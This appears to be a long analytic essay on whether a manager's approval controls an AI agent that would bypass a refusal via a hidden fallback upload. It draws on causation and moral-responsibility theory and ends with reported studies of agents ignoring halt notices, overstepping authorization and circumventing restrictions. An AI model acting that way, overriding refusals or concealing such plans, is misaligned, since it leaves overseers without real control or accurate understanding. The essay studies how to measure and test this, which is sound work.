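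An agent also doesn't have to be indifferent to the action to have a low q. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what he has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent can want to deliver the report and still prefer to leave it unsent once the manager has refused.

### Being able to get either outcome

Control can also be understood as an ability. On this view, the manager controls whether the client gets the report if she is able both to ensure that the client gets it and to prevent it. She doesn't have to use both abilities, so a manager who approves every request is still in control if a refusal would have stopped the report from reaching the client.

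When the agent has its fallback plan, the manager can ensure that the report arrives by approving it, but she can't prevent its arrival by refusing. Her ability to approve adds nothing, since the report would arrive anyway. If q = 0.1, she can't guarantee that the report stays unsent, but she has a 90% chance of stopping it. A yes-or-no answer would put her in the same category as a manager whose refusals never work, so 1 − q, the chance that a refusal works, is a more informative measure.

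What she knows matters too. For the chatbot that does the opposite of what users say, the effect of letting it continue is

P(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(H = 0)) = 0 − 1 = −1

The user's instruction fully determines the outcome, but the outcome is always the opposite of what the user asked for. A user who knew this could get either outcome by asking for the opposite, while a user who didn't would get the wrong one every time. The ability view should therefore require that the human can tell which answer leads to which outcome.

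Her control also depends on which actions we count as open to her. If she knows about the folder and can take it offline, she can refuse and keep the report from the client. She then controls the outcome, although not through her answer alone. She can't use that control if she learns about the folder only after the upload.

Nayebi's test for whether an off switch is functional comes close to the ability view. A switch is functional in a given state if waiting for the human and receiving the reply "off" leads to a shutdown state. The test can apply whether or not anyone presses the switch. However, Nayebi counts every state that follows an "off" reply as a shutdown state, so no switch could fail. We need a definition of shutdown that doesn't depend on the reply. If we define shutdown as E = 0, the manager's refusal is a functional switch when the agent has no fallback plan, but not when it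 has one.

Nayebi's scoring rule for deference has a similar weakness when we apply it outside the original game. It gives an agent full marks for waiting for the human's reply. The office agent waits, so it gets full marks even though it uploads the report if the reply is no.

Philosophers of responsibility also discuss guidance control, a weaker kind of control that doesn't require that the person could have brought about a different outcome.

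### Control over the route

The manager does control something, even when q = 1. Let C = 1 if the agent emails the report under an approval. Then

P(C = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(C = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 1 − 0 = 1

Her answer determines whether an email goes out, for every value of q. It also determines when the report arrives and what the firm's records show. These effects can matter a great deal. If the email is encrypted and anyone at the client's office can open the folder, who can read the report depends on how it is sent. A firm that must prove that a named person signed off each report needs the approval even if the contents would have been the same without it.

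Whether control over the route is enough depends on why she would refuse. If she objected only to using email that day, the upload would respect her wishes. If she objected because the report contained another client's figures, control over the route would be almost worthless to her.

She controls whether the email is "sent with permission", but only because giving permission is her own act. Sending the email is a separate event that her answer can influence. Suppose a fault keeps her answer from reaching the agent, which sends the email anyway. Her answer would still determine whether the email was sent with permission, while having no effect on what the agent did.

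Choosing a route also meets one loose standard of controllability. In the introduction to his thesis, Carey suggests that calling a system controllable presumably means the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on its actions. The office agent meets this standard even when it gets around every refusal, because it responds to a refusal by uploading instead of emailing. Obedience, which the thesis defines later, is a better standard because it requires a particular effect.

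Whether the office agent is even obedient, though, depends on what S = 0 means. The agent is obedient if S = 0 means only that it sends no email, but not if S = 0 means that the client gets nothing. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that researchers have paid too little attention to what shutdown means. Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. An agent that uploads a report after a refusal has not shut down in that sense, even if it sends no email.

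### The purpose of the causal definition

A defender of the modified definition can fairly reply that nobody offered it as a measure of control. Halpern defines causation only for particular events, whereas 1 − q describes the general effect of the manager's answers.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, even use the two ideas side by side. They start from a version of the rock-throwing story in which Billy waits and will throw only if Suzy doesn't. Its equations are those of the office with K = 1, and Suzy's throw is a cause of the broken bottle. They then define a separate quantity for how much an action a, compared with an alternative a′, raises the probability of an outcome φ:

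δ = max(0, P([A = a] φ) − P([A = a′] φ))

If we compare approving with refusing and take the report's arrival as the outcome, δ = 1 − q. So when q = 1, the approval is a cause even though δ is 0, and these two results don't contradict each other.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the person's own probabilities from before the action because they are measuring blame. If the manager doesn't know about the folder and believes that the agent would accept a refusal, her δ is 1, although her real effect on the outcome is 0. An assessment of control needs the agent's actual q.

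The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the definition, though an auditor still needs a separate measure of control.

### A test that looks at both answers

We could try to build a measure of control out of actual causation by considering both answers. Given the background facts of a particular day, let us say that the manager's answer controls the action if two conditions hold:

- If she approved, her approval would be an actual cause of the action (E = 1).
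- If she refused, her refusal would be an actual cause of its absence (E = 0).

When the agent has a fallback plan, the approval meets its condition in the office model. The refusal does not, because the action still happens under do(A = 0), so the refusal can't have caused its absence. When the agent has no plan, each answer is a but-for cause of its outcome, and therefore an actual cause, so both conditions hold. The two-sided test therefore gives the right answer in both cases.

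The test also avoids the problem of which variables to include. In the model with separate variables for the email and the upload, a refusal that the agent bypasses counts as a cause of the report's arrival. But the refusal isn't a cause of the report's absence, so the manager still fails the test. The result is the same in all five models of the office.

The repair works because it doesn't rely on the part of the definition that made the approval a cause. The two conditions can hold only if E is 1 after an approval and 0 after a refusal, and in that case the but-for test is enough to show that both hold. Holding the unused upload fixed never changes the result. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account of causation. The repair works under any of their definitions that accepts but-for causes and says that only outcomes that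 actually occurred can have causes.

In the example with q, a given day passes the two-sided test with probability 1 − q. Since the email always works after an approval, passing on every day that could occur is equivalent to obedience, so the repaired test is the same as Carey and Everitt's.

Both tests can fail an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the manager refuses, and the agent takes the request to her director, who has the authority to overrule her and does so. The client still gets the report, so the manager did not control whether it arrived, but the agent has followed a human decision. If A instead stands for the director's final answer, the same agent passes, provided it sends nothing when the director says no.

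## Responsibility when refusal would have changed nothing

Suppose the report contains another client's figures, and the manager approved it without noticing them. When she finds out about the folder, she says the leak isn't her responsibility, because the client would have received the figures whatever she answered. She is right that her answer made no difference to whether the client received them. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether this is an excuse, mostly using stories in which someone is ready to force an outcome but never has to.

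### Jones, Black and the manager

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle, which almost everyone then accepted, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt begins with threats. A man decides to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so badly that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible. But if he acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt holds him fully responsible, even though the threat would have been enough to move him without it. Coercion excuses people when it is why they act, not simply because it takes away their alternatives.

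An opponent can reply that the man could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt replaces the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself. Black watches Jones deliberate, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else, he will do whatever it takes, from hypnosis to direct manipulation of the brain, to make Jones choose and perform that action. Jones chooses it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in leading Jones to act.

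Frankfurt accepts that what Jones does is not up to him. Jones determines only whether he does it on his own or because Black intervenes, much as the manager determines only the route to the outcome. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does could replace Black.

The office agent almost fits that description, with the manager as Jones. But Black would have changed Jones's decision, whereas the agent would leave the manager's refusal in place and act despite it. She could therefore have refused, so even someone who accepts the principle Frankfurt argues against can hold her responsible for approving. Refusing, however, would not have prevented what her approval led to.

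If the manager seemed about to refuse, an agent more like Black would reword its request, leave out awkward facts and keep asking until she agreed. Then A itself would be 1 whatever she was first inclined to answer. If she approved the agent's first, honest request, she would be in Jones's position.

The difference matters for a common objection to Frankfurt, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom. Black needs some sign before he can intervene, such as a moment of hesitation, and Jones could have given that sign, so he had at least a slight alternative. The manager had a more substantial one, because she could have refused deliberately and for a good reason, even though the agent would then have sent the figures against her instructions.

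*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy altogether, although it also holds that people can be responsible in a deterministic world. On this view, Frankfurt's example of Black gives people who start from the commonsense belief that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise no reason to give it up. They can still hold the manager responsible for approving. It is harder to say whether she is also responsible for the client's having the figures.

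### An assassin, a missile and an upload

Peter van Inwagen extended the traditional requirement to consequences, holding that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. Fischer and Ravizza disagree in *The Inevitable* (1992). In their example, Sam plans to murder the mayor, for bad reasons that are entirely his own, and tells his friend Jack. Jack worries that Sam will lose his nerve, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that can make him go through with it. Sam never wavers, and he shoots the mayor without the device's help. Sam seems responsible for the fact that the mayor died, although he could not have prevented it.

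Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the mayor's particular death from the fact that the mayor died somehow. The particular death would have been a different event if Jack's device had helped produce it. The manager's excuse concerns only the fact that the client got the report one way or another.

The excuse that refusing would have changed nothing does work in another example from the same paper. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it to a less populated part of the city. She may well be responsible for which part it hits, but she doesn't seem responsible for its hitting Washington.

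Under van Inwagen's requirement, neither Sam nor Joan is responsible. Robert Heinaman proposed instead that people are responsible for whatever their knowing and intentional acts help to explain. Fischer and Ravizza object that this makes Joan responsible for the city's bombing, since her act helps to explain it as much as Sam's shot helps to explain the mayor's death. A satisfactory test has to distinguish Sam's case from Joan's.

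Under their own test, we consider what would have happened if the person had acted differently, leaving out any triggering event that did not actually occur. A triggering event is one that would start a new sequence leading to the same outcome. Jack never activated his device, so we leave its activation out, and the mayor lives if Sam doesn't shoot. Elizabeth did launch her missile, so we keep the launch in, and the missile hits the city whatever Joan does.

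The agent never started the upload, so we leave that out too. The client then gets nothing if the manager refuses, so she is responsible for the client having the figures. This is the same step as holding F at 0 under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and Fischer and Ravizza's examples give a moral reason for it. When we ask whose decision led to an outcome, it doesn't matter that somebody else would have produced it later.

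But the two tests disagree about Joan. Her case has the same equations as the railway switch, with two districts in place of two tracks, so the modified definition counts her act as a cause of the city being hit. Fischer and Ravizza set aside only events that would have started something new, while the modified definition also lets us hold fixed the fact that a missile already in the air does not land in a particular district. A list of actual causes can therefore include people who only redirected a process they could not stop.

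The manager seems more like Sam than like Joan, because nothing was on its way to the client until she answered. One could say that she merely chose the channel, since the agent had already adopted its plan and was set on getting the report to the client. But Jack had also installed his device and committed himself to using it before Sam fired. Both Jack and the agent were ready to act, but neither had yet started a process that would lead to the outcome.

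If the agent had begun a slow upload while waiting for the manager's answer, the upload would have continued even if she had refused. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, read literally, her case would then be much like Joan's. Under the modified definition, her approval is a cause in both versions, provided the model has a variable for whether the upload finishes. So to judge the manager, we need to know what the agent had already started when she answered, as well as whether her approval was a cause.

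### Owning a decision without being able to change the outcome

Fischer and Ravizza later named two kinds of control. Regulative control is the ability to bring about either outcome. People have guidance control if the outcome results from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. A learner in a car with dual controls might steer right when the instructor would have turned the car right if she hadn't. She has guidance control but not regulative control, because she could not have made the car go anywhere else.

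On this account, responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) had already argued that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control.

The manager had no regulative control over whether the client got the figures. Whether she had guidance control depends on how she came to approve the report. If she usually reads the reports and refuses when she finds a mistake, her approval was a decision that responded to reasons, even though she missed a mistake this time. If she approves every request without opening the report, nothing in it could have changed her answer. She may still be to blame for falling into that habit, but it is hard to say that she decided to send this particular report.

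The approval is an actual cause in both cases, because the equations don't represent why A = 1. This verdict can support a claim that she owns the report and that it went out on her decision, not on the agent's fallback. That claim is useful when a firm wants someone to answer for a report. To establish it, the firm also has to know that she made a real decision when she approved the report.

It may also matter whether she gave the approval or let it happen. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's stories, John sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Most philosophers conclude that John is responsible for his callousness but not for the child's death.

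Suppose the agent emails each report after an hour unless the manager objects, and would use the folder if she did. If she lets the hour pass and A = 1 now stands for her silence, the equations are unchanged, and the modified definition again calls A = 1 a cause of the report's arrival. But if the drowning is the right comparison, the manager is responsible for the arrival if she says yes and not if she says nothing. A firm that counts silence as approval may therefore get the same causal verdict without anyone having made the decision.

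### What the manager knew

Everything so far would apply to a manager who had never heard of the folder. Her beliefs are central in Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), which gives three conditions for being responsible for an outcome:

- Control: the decision-maker had control over the action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Belief: the decision-maker believed that some other action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome.

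Beckers wants conditions that today's AI systems could meet and use in their own decisions, so the control condition is easy to meet. A system counts as controlling any action that results from the correct operation of its program. The same conditions can be applied to a human, and they require the manager to control her answer, A, not E.

Beckers uses the 2021 definition of causation, under which an action is not a cause if its alternative would lead to the outcome along the same path or part of it. In the office model with A, K, F and E, the approval leads straight to the arrival, and a refusal would have led there only through the upload, so the approval is a cause. Beckers applies the same definition to a Frankfurt case in which Jones poisons Smith, and Black would otherwise have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith. The poisoning is also a cause, and Beckers calls the structure a standard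 case of early preemption.

The belief condition has two parts, and meeting either is enough:

1. The decision-maker believed that another action would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The decision-maker believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but would have been less likely to cause it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work on blame suggests a condition with only part 1. Beckers adds part 2 because of cases like a firing squad of ten soldiers. Under part 1 alone, none of the soldiers would be responsible, because each is certain that the others will shoot and so doesn't believe that holding fire would make the prisoner's death less likely.

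A manager who doesn't know about the folder believes that refusing would keep the report from the client. Her belief is false, but the condition depends only on what she believed, so she meets part 1 and is responsible for the report's arrival.

A manager who is certain that the agent would use the folder can't meet part 1, because she gives the arrival a probability of 1 whatever she answers. But she also knows that approving would cause the arrival, while in the four-variable model refusing and leaving the delivery to the agent would not. Since she could have refused, she meets part 2 and is responsible too.

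A small change to the model, adding the email variable C, reverses this verdict on the informed manager. The approval then leads to the arrival through C, and the refusal leads to it through F. Neither path contains the other, so each answer would be a cause of the arrival. Refusing is no longer less likely to cause it, so part 2 fails and the informed manager is not responsible.

If we change the agent so that it uploads whenever an email goes missing, the manager is responsible again. A refusal would then lead to the arrival through the missing email and the upload. That path contains every variable on the approval's path, so the refusal no longer counts as a cause. It is hard to believe that her responsibility depends on whether the agent reacts to a refusal or to a missing email. The idea behind part 2, that people shouldn't be the cause of something bad when they don't have to be, is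 more convincing than its formal version.

### Degrees of responsibility

Beckers also measures how responsible someone is by adding two differences between the chosen action and the best alternative: how much more likely the decision-maker thought the chosen action made the outcome, and how much more likely that action was to cause it. A weight α, whose value Beckers leaves open, sets the importance of the second difference.

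The first difference is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, which is 1 − q if q is now the manager's own probability that the agent would get around a refusal. Approving is certain to cause the arrival. In the four-variable model, refusing has no chance of causing it, so the second difference is 1:

d = (1 − q) + α

With C in the model, a refusal causes the arrival whenever the agent gets around it, so the second difference is also 1 − q:

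d = (1 − q) + α(1 − q) = (1 − q)(1 + α)

The table uses α = 0.5 purely as an illustration. The scores can exceed 1, so they are useful for comparison only.

| Manager's belief, q | Four-variable model | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In both models, the manager is less responsible the surer she is that refusing would change nothing. An agent that hides its fallback plan therefore leaves her more responsible than one that tells her about it, although she has no more control over the outcome.

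### Knowing that refusal is pointless

Levy argues in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable* that knowing about the backup can sometimes excuse someone completely. Levy accepts that an inevitable outcome is normally no excuse when the backup never had to act, but argues that a person who knows about the backup and what it would do might be excused even though she acted of her own free will. Levy uses this to criticize Fischer and Ravizza. Beckers takes their side, citing another of their missile cases, in which someone knows that the outcome will happen anyway and is still responsible for choosing to cause it.

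Frankfurt concludes that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. This principle is about actions, and the manager could have refused, but we can extend it to consequences by asking why she approved.

Suppose she knows about the folder but approves the report because she thinks it is fine. Knowing about the folder doesn't influence her answer. She is like the man who knew about the threat but acted on his own earlier decision, and she has no better excuse than a manager who knew nothing about the folder.

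Now suppose she has spotted the other client's figures and wants to refuse. She knows that if she does, the agent will put the report in a folder that anyone at the client's office can open, whereas only one person can read the email. She approves the email to limit the damage. That makes her much more like Joan, and blaming her for the leak seems wrong, although we might ask why she didn't take the folder offline or warn the other client.

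The two managers have the same beliefs about what approving or refusing would lead to, so Beckers's conditions don't distinguish them. The modified definition doesn't either. Knowing that refusal would change nothing seems to excuse a manager only if that knowledge is why she approved.

### What the agent intended

An unused fallback plan is still evidence of what the agent is trying to do. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what would have made another action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed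 anyway.

If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is provably an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If no other decision would have changed the outcome in particular circumstances, the outcome there could not have been a reason for the decision, so the definition of intention excludes it. In the circumstances that remain, another decision would have changed the outcome, so the decision passes an ordinary but-for test with no other variable held fixed.

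It follows that nobody can intentionally cause something they believe will happen whatever they do. The manager can intentionally cause the report's arrival if she doesn't know about the folder, but not if she is certain the agent will use it. Her approval is an actual cause in both cases. The theorem only lets us infer causation from intention, so the fact that her approval is a cause gives no evidence that she meant the report to arrive.

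The definition also implies that, by keeping its plan, the agent intends the report to be delivered on days the manager refuses. Suppose the agent values a delivered report at 1 and a missing one at 0, the plan has no downside, and the manager refuses on 5% of days. The agent expects an average score of 1 with the plan and 0.95 without it. If something else guaranteed delivery on the days she refuses, the agent could drop the plan and still expect 1. If the guarantee covered only the days she approves, dropping the plan would still give 0.95, because the report arrives on those days anyway.

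Ward and colleagues count only the smallest set of circumstances that accounts for the difference between two policies. So by keeping the plan rather than dropping it, the agent intends the client to get the report on days when the manager refuses, but intends nothing by the plan on days when she approves. Compared with sending nothing, the agent's policy does intentionally cause delivery on those days, but the firm wants it to do that.

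Ward and colleagues distinguish this kind of intention from intentions for the future, such as a resolution to act tomorrow. A fallback plan looks like the second kind, but their definition can still cover it because they assess the agent's whole policy, including what it would do if the human refused.

They also propose inferring an agent's intentions from its behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. The equivalent test for the office agent would be to refuse the email, arrange for the client to have the report already, and see whether the agent still uploads it.

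A change in behaviour can have explanations other than intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but declined when the user added that he already knew how to make it. This seems to show that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned the explosive.

### What we can hold against the agent

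When the manager approves, the plan is not a cause of the report's arrival, so it gives us no grounds to blame the agent for the arrival, though we can still object to the plan itself. Fischer and Ravizza call Jack no better than Sam, although Jack's device did nothing. Beckers describes a second assassin whose bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed from the first assassin's bullet. The second assassin isn't responsible for the death, but his action was still blameworthy.

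Jack installed a device and the assassin fired a gun, but an agent's fallback plan may be only a tendency to look for another route when someone refuses. People disagree about whether we should blame a person for a disposition that never leads to action. A firm can refuse to run software with that disposition, or remove the agent's access to the folder, without settling that question.

There are two possible complaints against the agent, whatever the manager answered. The first is that it was prepared to override a refusal. The second is that it asked for permission without telling her this, which led her to believe her answer would decide whether the client got the report. If the agent had told her about the folder, only the first complaint would remain. If the firm had told the agent to use the folder whenever a manager objected to email, neither complaint would apply.

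### How people divide causation between humans and AI

Philosophers' opinions about Jones and Joan may not match what most people would say about an AI agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. In every study, participants read a story in which an AI system and a human contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each contributor from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and estimated how likely the outcome would have been without that contributor.

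In the first study, with 50 participants, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to hack accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. Each cell gives the human's average, then the AI's.

| Who decided what | Causality | Blame | Likelihood without this party |
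|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 24 / 22 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 41 / 19 |
| AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 48 / 29 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the agent, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Their causal ratings must therefore reflect something besides dependence. This somewhat supports the idea that people use "cause" partly to say whose decision it was. The result is not evidence about preemption, because both contributions seemed necessary.

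In the third study, the AI and the human swapped roles. When the AI ordered the hacking and the human carried it out, participants rated the human at about 83 for causality and the AI at 57. People also rated the human higher when the human gave the order. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack accounts, the human's average rose to 92 and the AI's fell below 30. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from instructions.

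The manager's approval falls between these cases. She agreed to a specific action, unlike the user who only asked for money, but she didn't choose it herself, unlike the user who ordered the hacking. People might hold the agent more responsible if they mainly care about who chose the means, or the manager if they care more about who had the authority to say no.

The other two studies suggest that how a story is told could also affect the result. Adding a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted lowered the user's average causality rating from 51 to 25 when the user had only asked for money. A manager might likewise seem less of a cause just because the story mentions a separate upload tool, whether or not that tool was a backup.

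Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work in which people gave each participant less responsibility when any one of several actions was enough for the outcome. Beckers cites a 2021 experiment by Kirfel and Lagnado with a related result. When either of two actions was enough, people held someone who acted in character more responsible than someone who acted out of character. Both actions happen in such cases, whereas in the office the upload never starts, and people may treat that quite differently.

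None of the scenarios, as Carro and Lagnado describe them, includes a request for permission or a second route held in reserve. We therefore can't tell from their results whether people would call the approval a cause, or whether they would blame the manager less after hearing about the folder. Opinions about assassins with backups are a poor substitute for that evidence, because an assassin intends harm and the manager does not, and intention strongly influenced the ratings.

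A direct experiment would keep the approval, the email and the harm the same for everyone, and mention the upload tool in every version. It would vary whether the agent had a fallback plan and whether the manager knew about it. Researchers would need to ask participants separately whether the manager caused the leak, was responsible for it and could have prevented it, since answers to a single question about causation could mix these judgments.

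## What tests of AI agents can show about an unused fallback plan

In the office example, we supposed that the agent would upload the report after a refusal. A firm with a real agent has to work out what the agent would have done if it had received a different answer, using a test or its log of requests, answers and actions.

### Two agents with the same log

Suppose the firm runs two agents for a year, one that never has a fallback plan and one that always does, and the manager approves every request from both. Every line in both logs is A = 1, F = 0, E = 1, because when A is 1, F = K ∧ ¬A is 0 for either value of K.

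The firm wants to know q = P(E = 1 | do(A = 0)), the probability that the action goes ahead after a refusal. The logs contain only approvals, so they give P(E = 1 | A = 1), which is 1 for both agents. A thousand approvals are equally likely whether q = 0 or q = 1, so someone who began the year thinking there was an even chance that an agent had a fallback plan should still think so at the end.

A few real refusals help less than one might expect. Let r be the share of requests that the manager refuses, v the share of those that the agent carries out anyway, and w the share of approved requests that it would have carried out if she had refused. Then

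q = r × v + (1 − r) × w

The log gives r and v but not w, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the manager refuses 3% of requests and the agent accepts every refusal, q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.97.

The value of w may differ from v, because managers refuse for reasons. Suppose this manager refuses only reports with mistakes, and the agent uses the folder only for reports it has checked and found correct. The agent might then accept every refusal she actually gives, although it would have bypassed a refusal of almost any report she approved.

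### What happens when users approve 97% of requests

A refusal rate of 3% is realistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Both posts argue for letting an automated check replace most of these requests, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise how rarely people refuse. Anthropic also concedes that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

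If users approve 97% of requests, a firm has to collect 10,000 requests to see 300 refusals. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off, so some sessions yield no answers. People are more critical of larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one permission request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. But if people approve almost anything, A = 1 is weak evidence that anyone judged the action acceptable, and no evidence of what a refusal would have done.

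### Refusing at random

The firm can estimate q by refusing a random sample of requests, say one in twenty, before the manager sees them. Because the random choice doesn't depend on the quality of the report or on whether the agent has a fallback plan that day, the share of these refusals that the agent bypasses is an unbiased estimate of q. If a refused report is urgent, the manager can still approve it once someone has checked that it hasn't already reached the client.

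One refusal is enough to distinguish an agent that always goes ahead from one that never does. Many are necessary because an agent may go ahead only occasionally. If each refusal independently has probability q of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in n refusals is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 refusals without a failure, the rule gives 3/300, or 1%. If q were 1%, 300 refusals in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

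| Random refusals, no failures | Rule of three | Exact bound | Requests needed at one refusal in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 600 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 60,000 |

One failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. It would also prove that the agent is not obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires q = 0. No number of refusals without a failure can prove that the agent is obedient.

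The calculation depends on the agent treating the lottery's refusals like the manager's. If the lottery refuses instantly and gives no reason, while the manager takes ten minutes and explains herself, an agent could accept one kind of refusal and bypass the other. The refusals also have to be independent trials. The firm would learn very little about the following week from three hundred refusals in a week when the shared folder was offline. And the bound is an average over the requests in the lottery, so a clean record on monthly reports doesn't show that the agent would accept a refusal when it asks to delete files.

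Testers also have to check every route to the outcome, for long enough to catch a late upload, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. An agent that tries something else after a refusal may be doing what its developer intended. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, for example, Claude receives an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed but not to work around the block. In the office example, sending the client a corrected report might be welcome, but uploading the refused one would not be.

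### How often agents went ahead

The test closest to this design is in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* by Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026). They put three models in a simulated shop's customer service system and prepared 100 cases for each. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No software would have blocked a rejected action, and the researchers checked the shop's records instead of relying on what the model said. The models carried out 293 of the 300 approved actions and none of the 300 rejected ones. In 72 further rejections, the researchers added pressure such as an urgent shipment, and again no model carried out the action.

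Pooling the 300 rejections gives the 1% bound, but only for the average of the three models. One model could have a q of 3% if the others had a q of 0. For each model separately, the rule of three gives a bound of 3%, and Deng and colleagues use a more cautious formula that gives 3.7%. They chose cases where they expected trouble and say their results don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

Requests to stop a task already under way have had much less success. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents carry out a routine health check on a server and sent a notice to halt after their first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not stop in any of the 40 runs. In half of the runs, the notice appeared in the server's output, where agents have some reason to distrust instructions because attackers plant them there. In the other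 20, it appeared in the conversation itself, and the agents mentioned it every time but still finished the task.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server task. On a simulated task, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. Refusing access at the outset worked better, and four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and an agent that continues a task it has already started is more like the slow upload than like a fallback that only a refusal sets off. Still, the models differed enough that inferring one model's q from another's is risky.

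Other studies count actions outside an agent's authorisation, whether or not anyone refused them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran 286 tasks on four models, each with two settings for reasoning effort and three kinds of supporting software. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. They could consult a simulated user, who would refuse any proposal to overstep. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. The 14.0% is not a rate of action after refusal, since it includes runs in which the agent asked about something else. The comparison also doesn't prove that asking helps, because the agents chose when to ask.

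The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more serious behaviour in July 2026, while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no specific instruction against such actions, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent and the formula for random refusals doesn't apply. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other settings.

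OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got past a restriction and also published them. OpenAI suspended access, retrained the model and added monitoring, and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so these incidents show that this behaviour happens, but not how often.

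### From ignored refusals to a preempted plan

These studies show that some agents carry on after an instruction to stop, and that some look for another route when software blocks them, but not that any particular agent had a fallback plan when a human approved its request. If 20% of similar agents behaved this way, that would only be a reason to suspect that this one had such a plan.

K is a claim about the agent, but q describes the whole system, so even a measured q above zero need not come from a plan. Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows, which are fixed sequences of automated steps, and found that 4 of 59 performed the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the human's answer. The fourth checked it, but a programming mistake made its rejection branch record the status as "Approved". Similarly, a low q may not be due to the agent. When Munirathinam added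 software that ended the run as soon as the halt notice appeared, the software stopped all 120 runs, regardless of what the model would have done.

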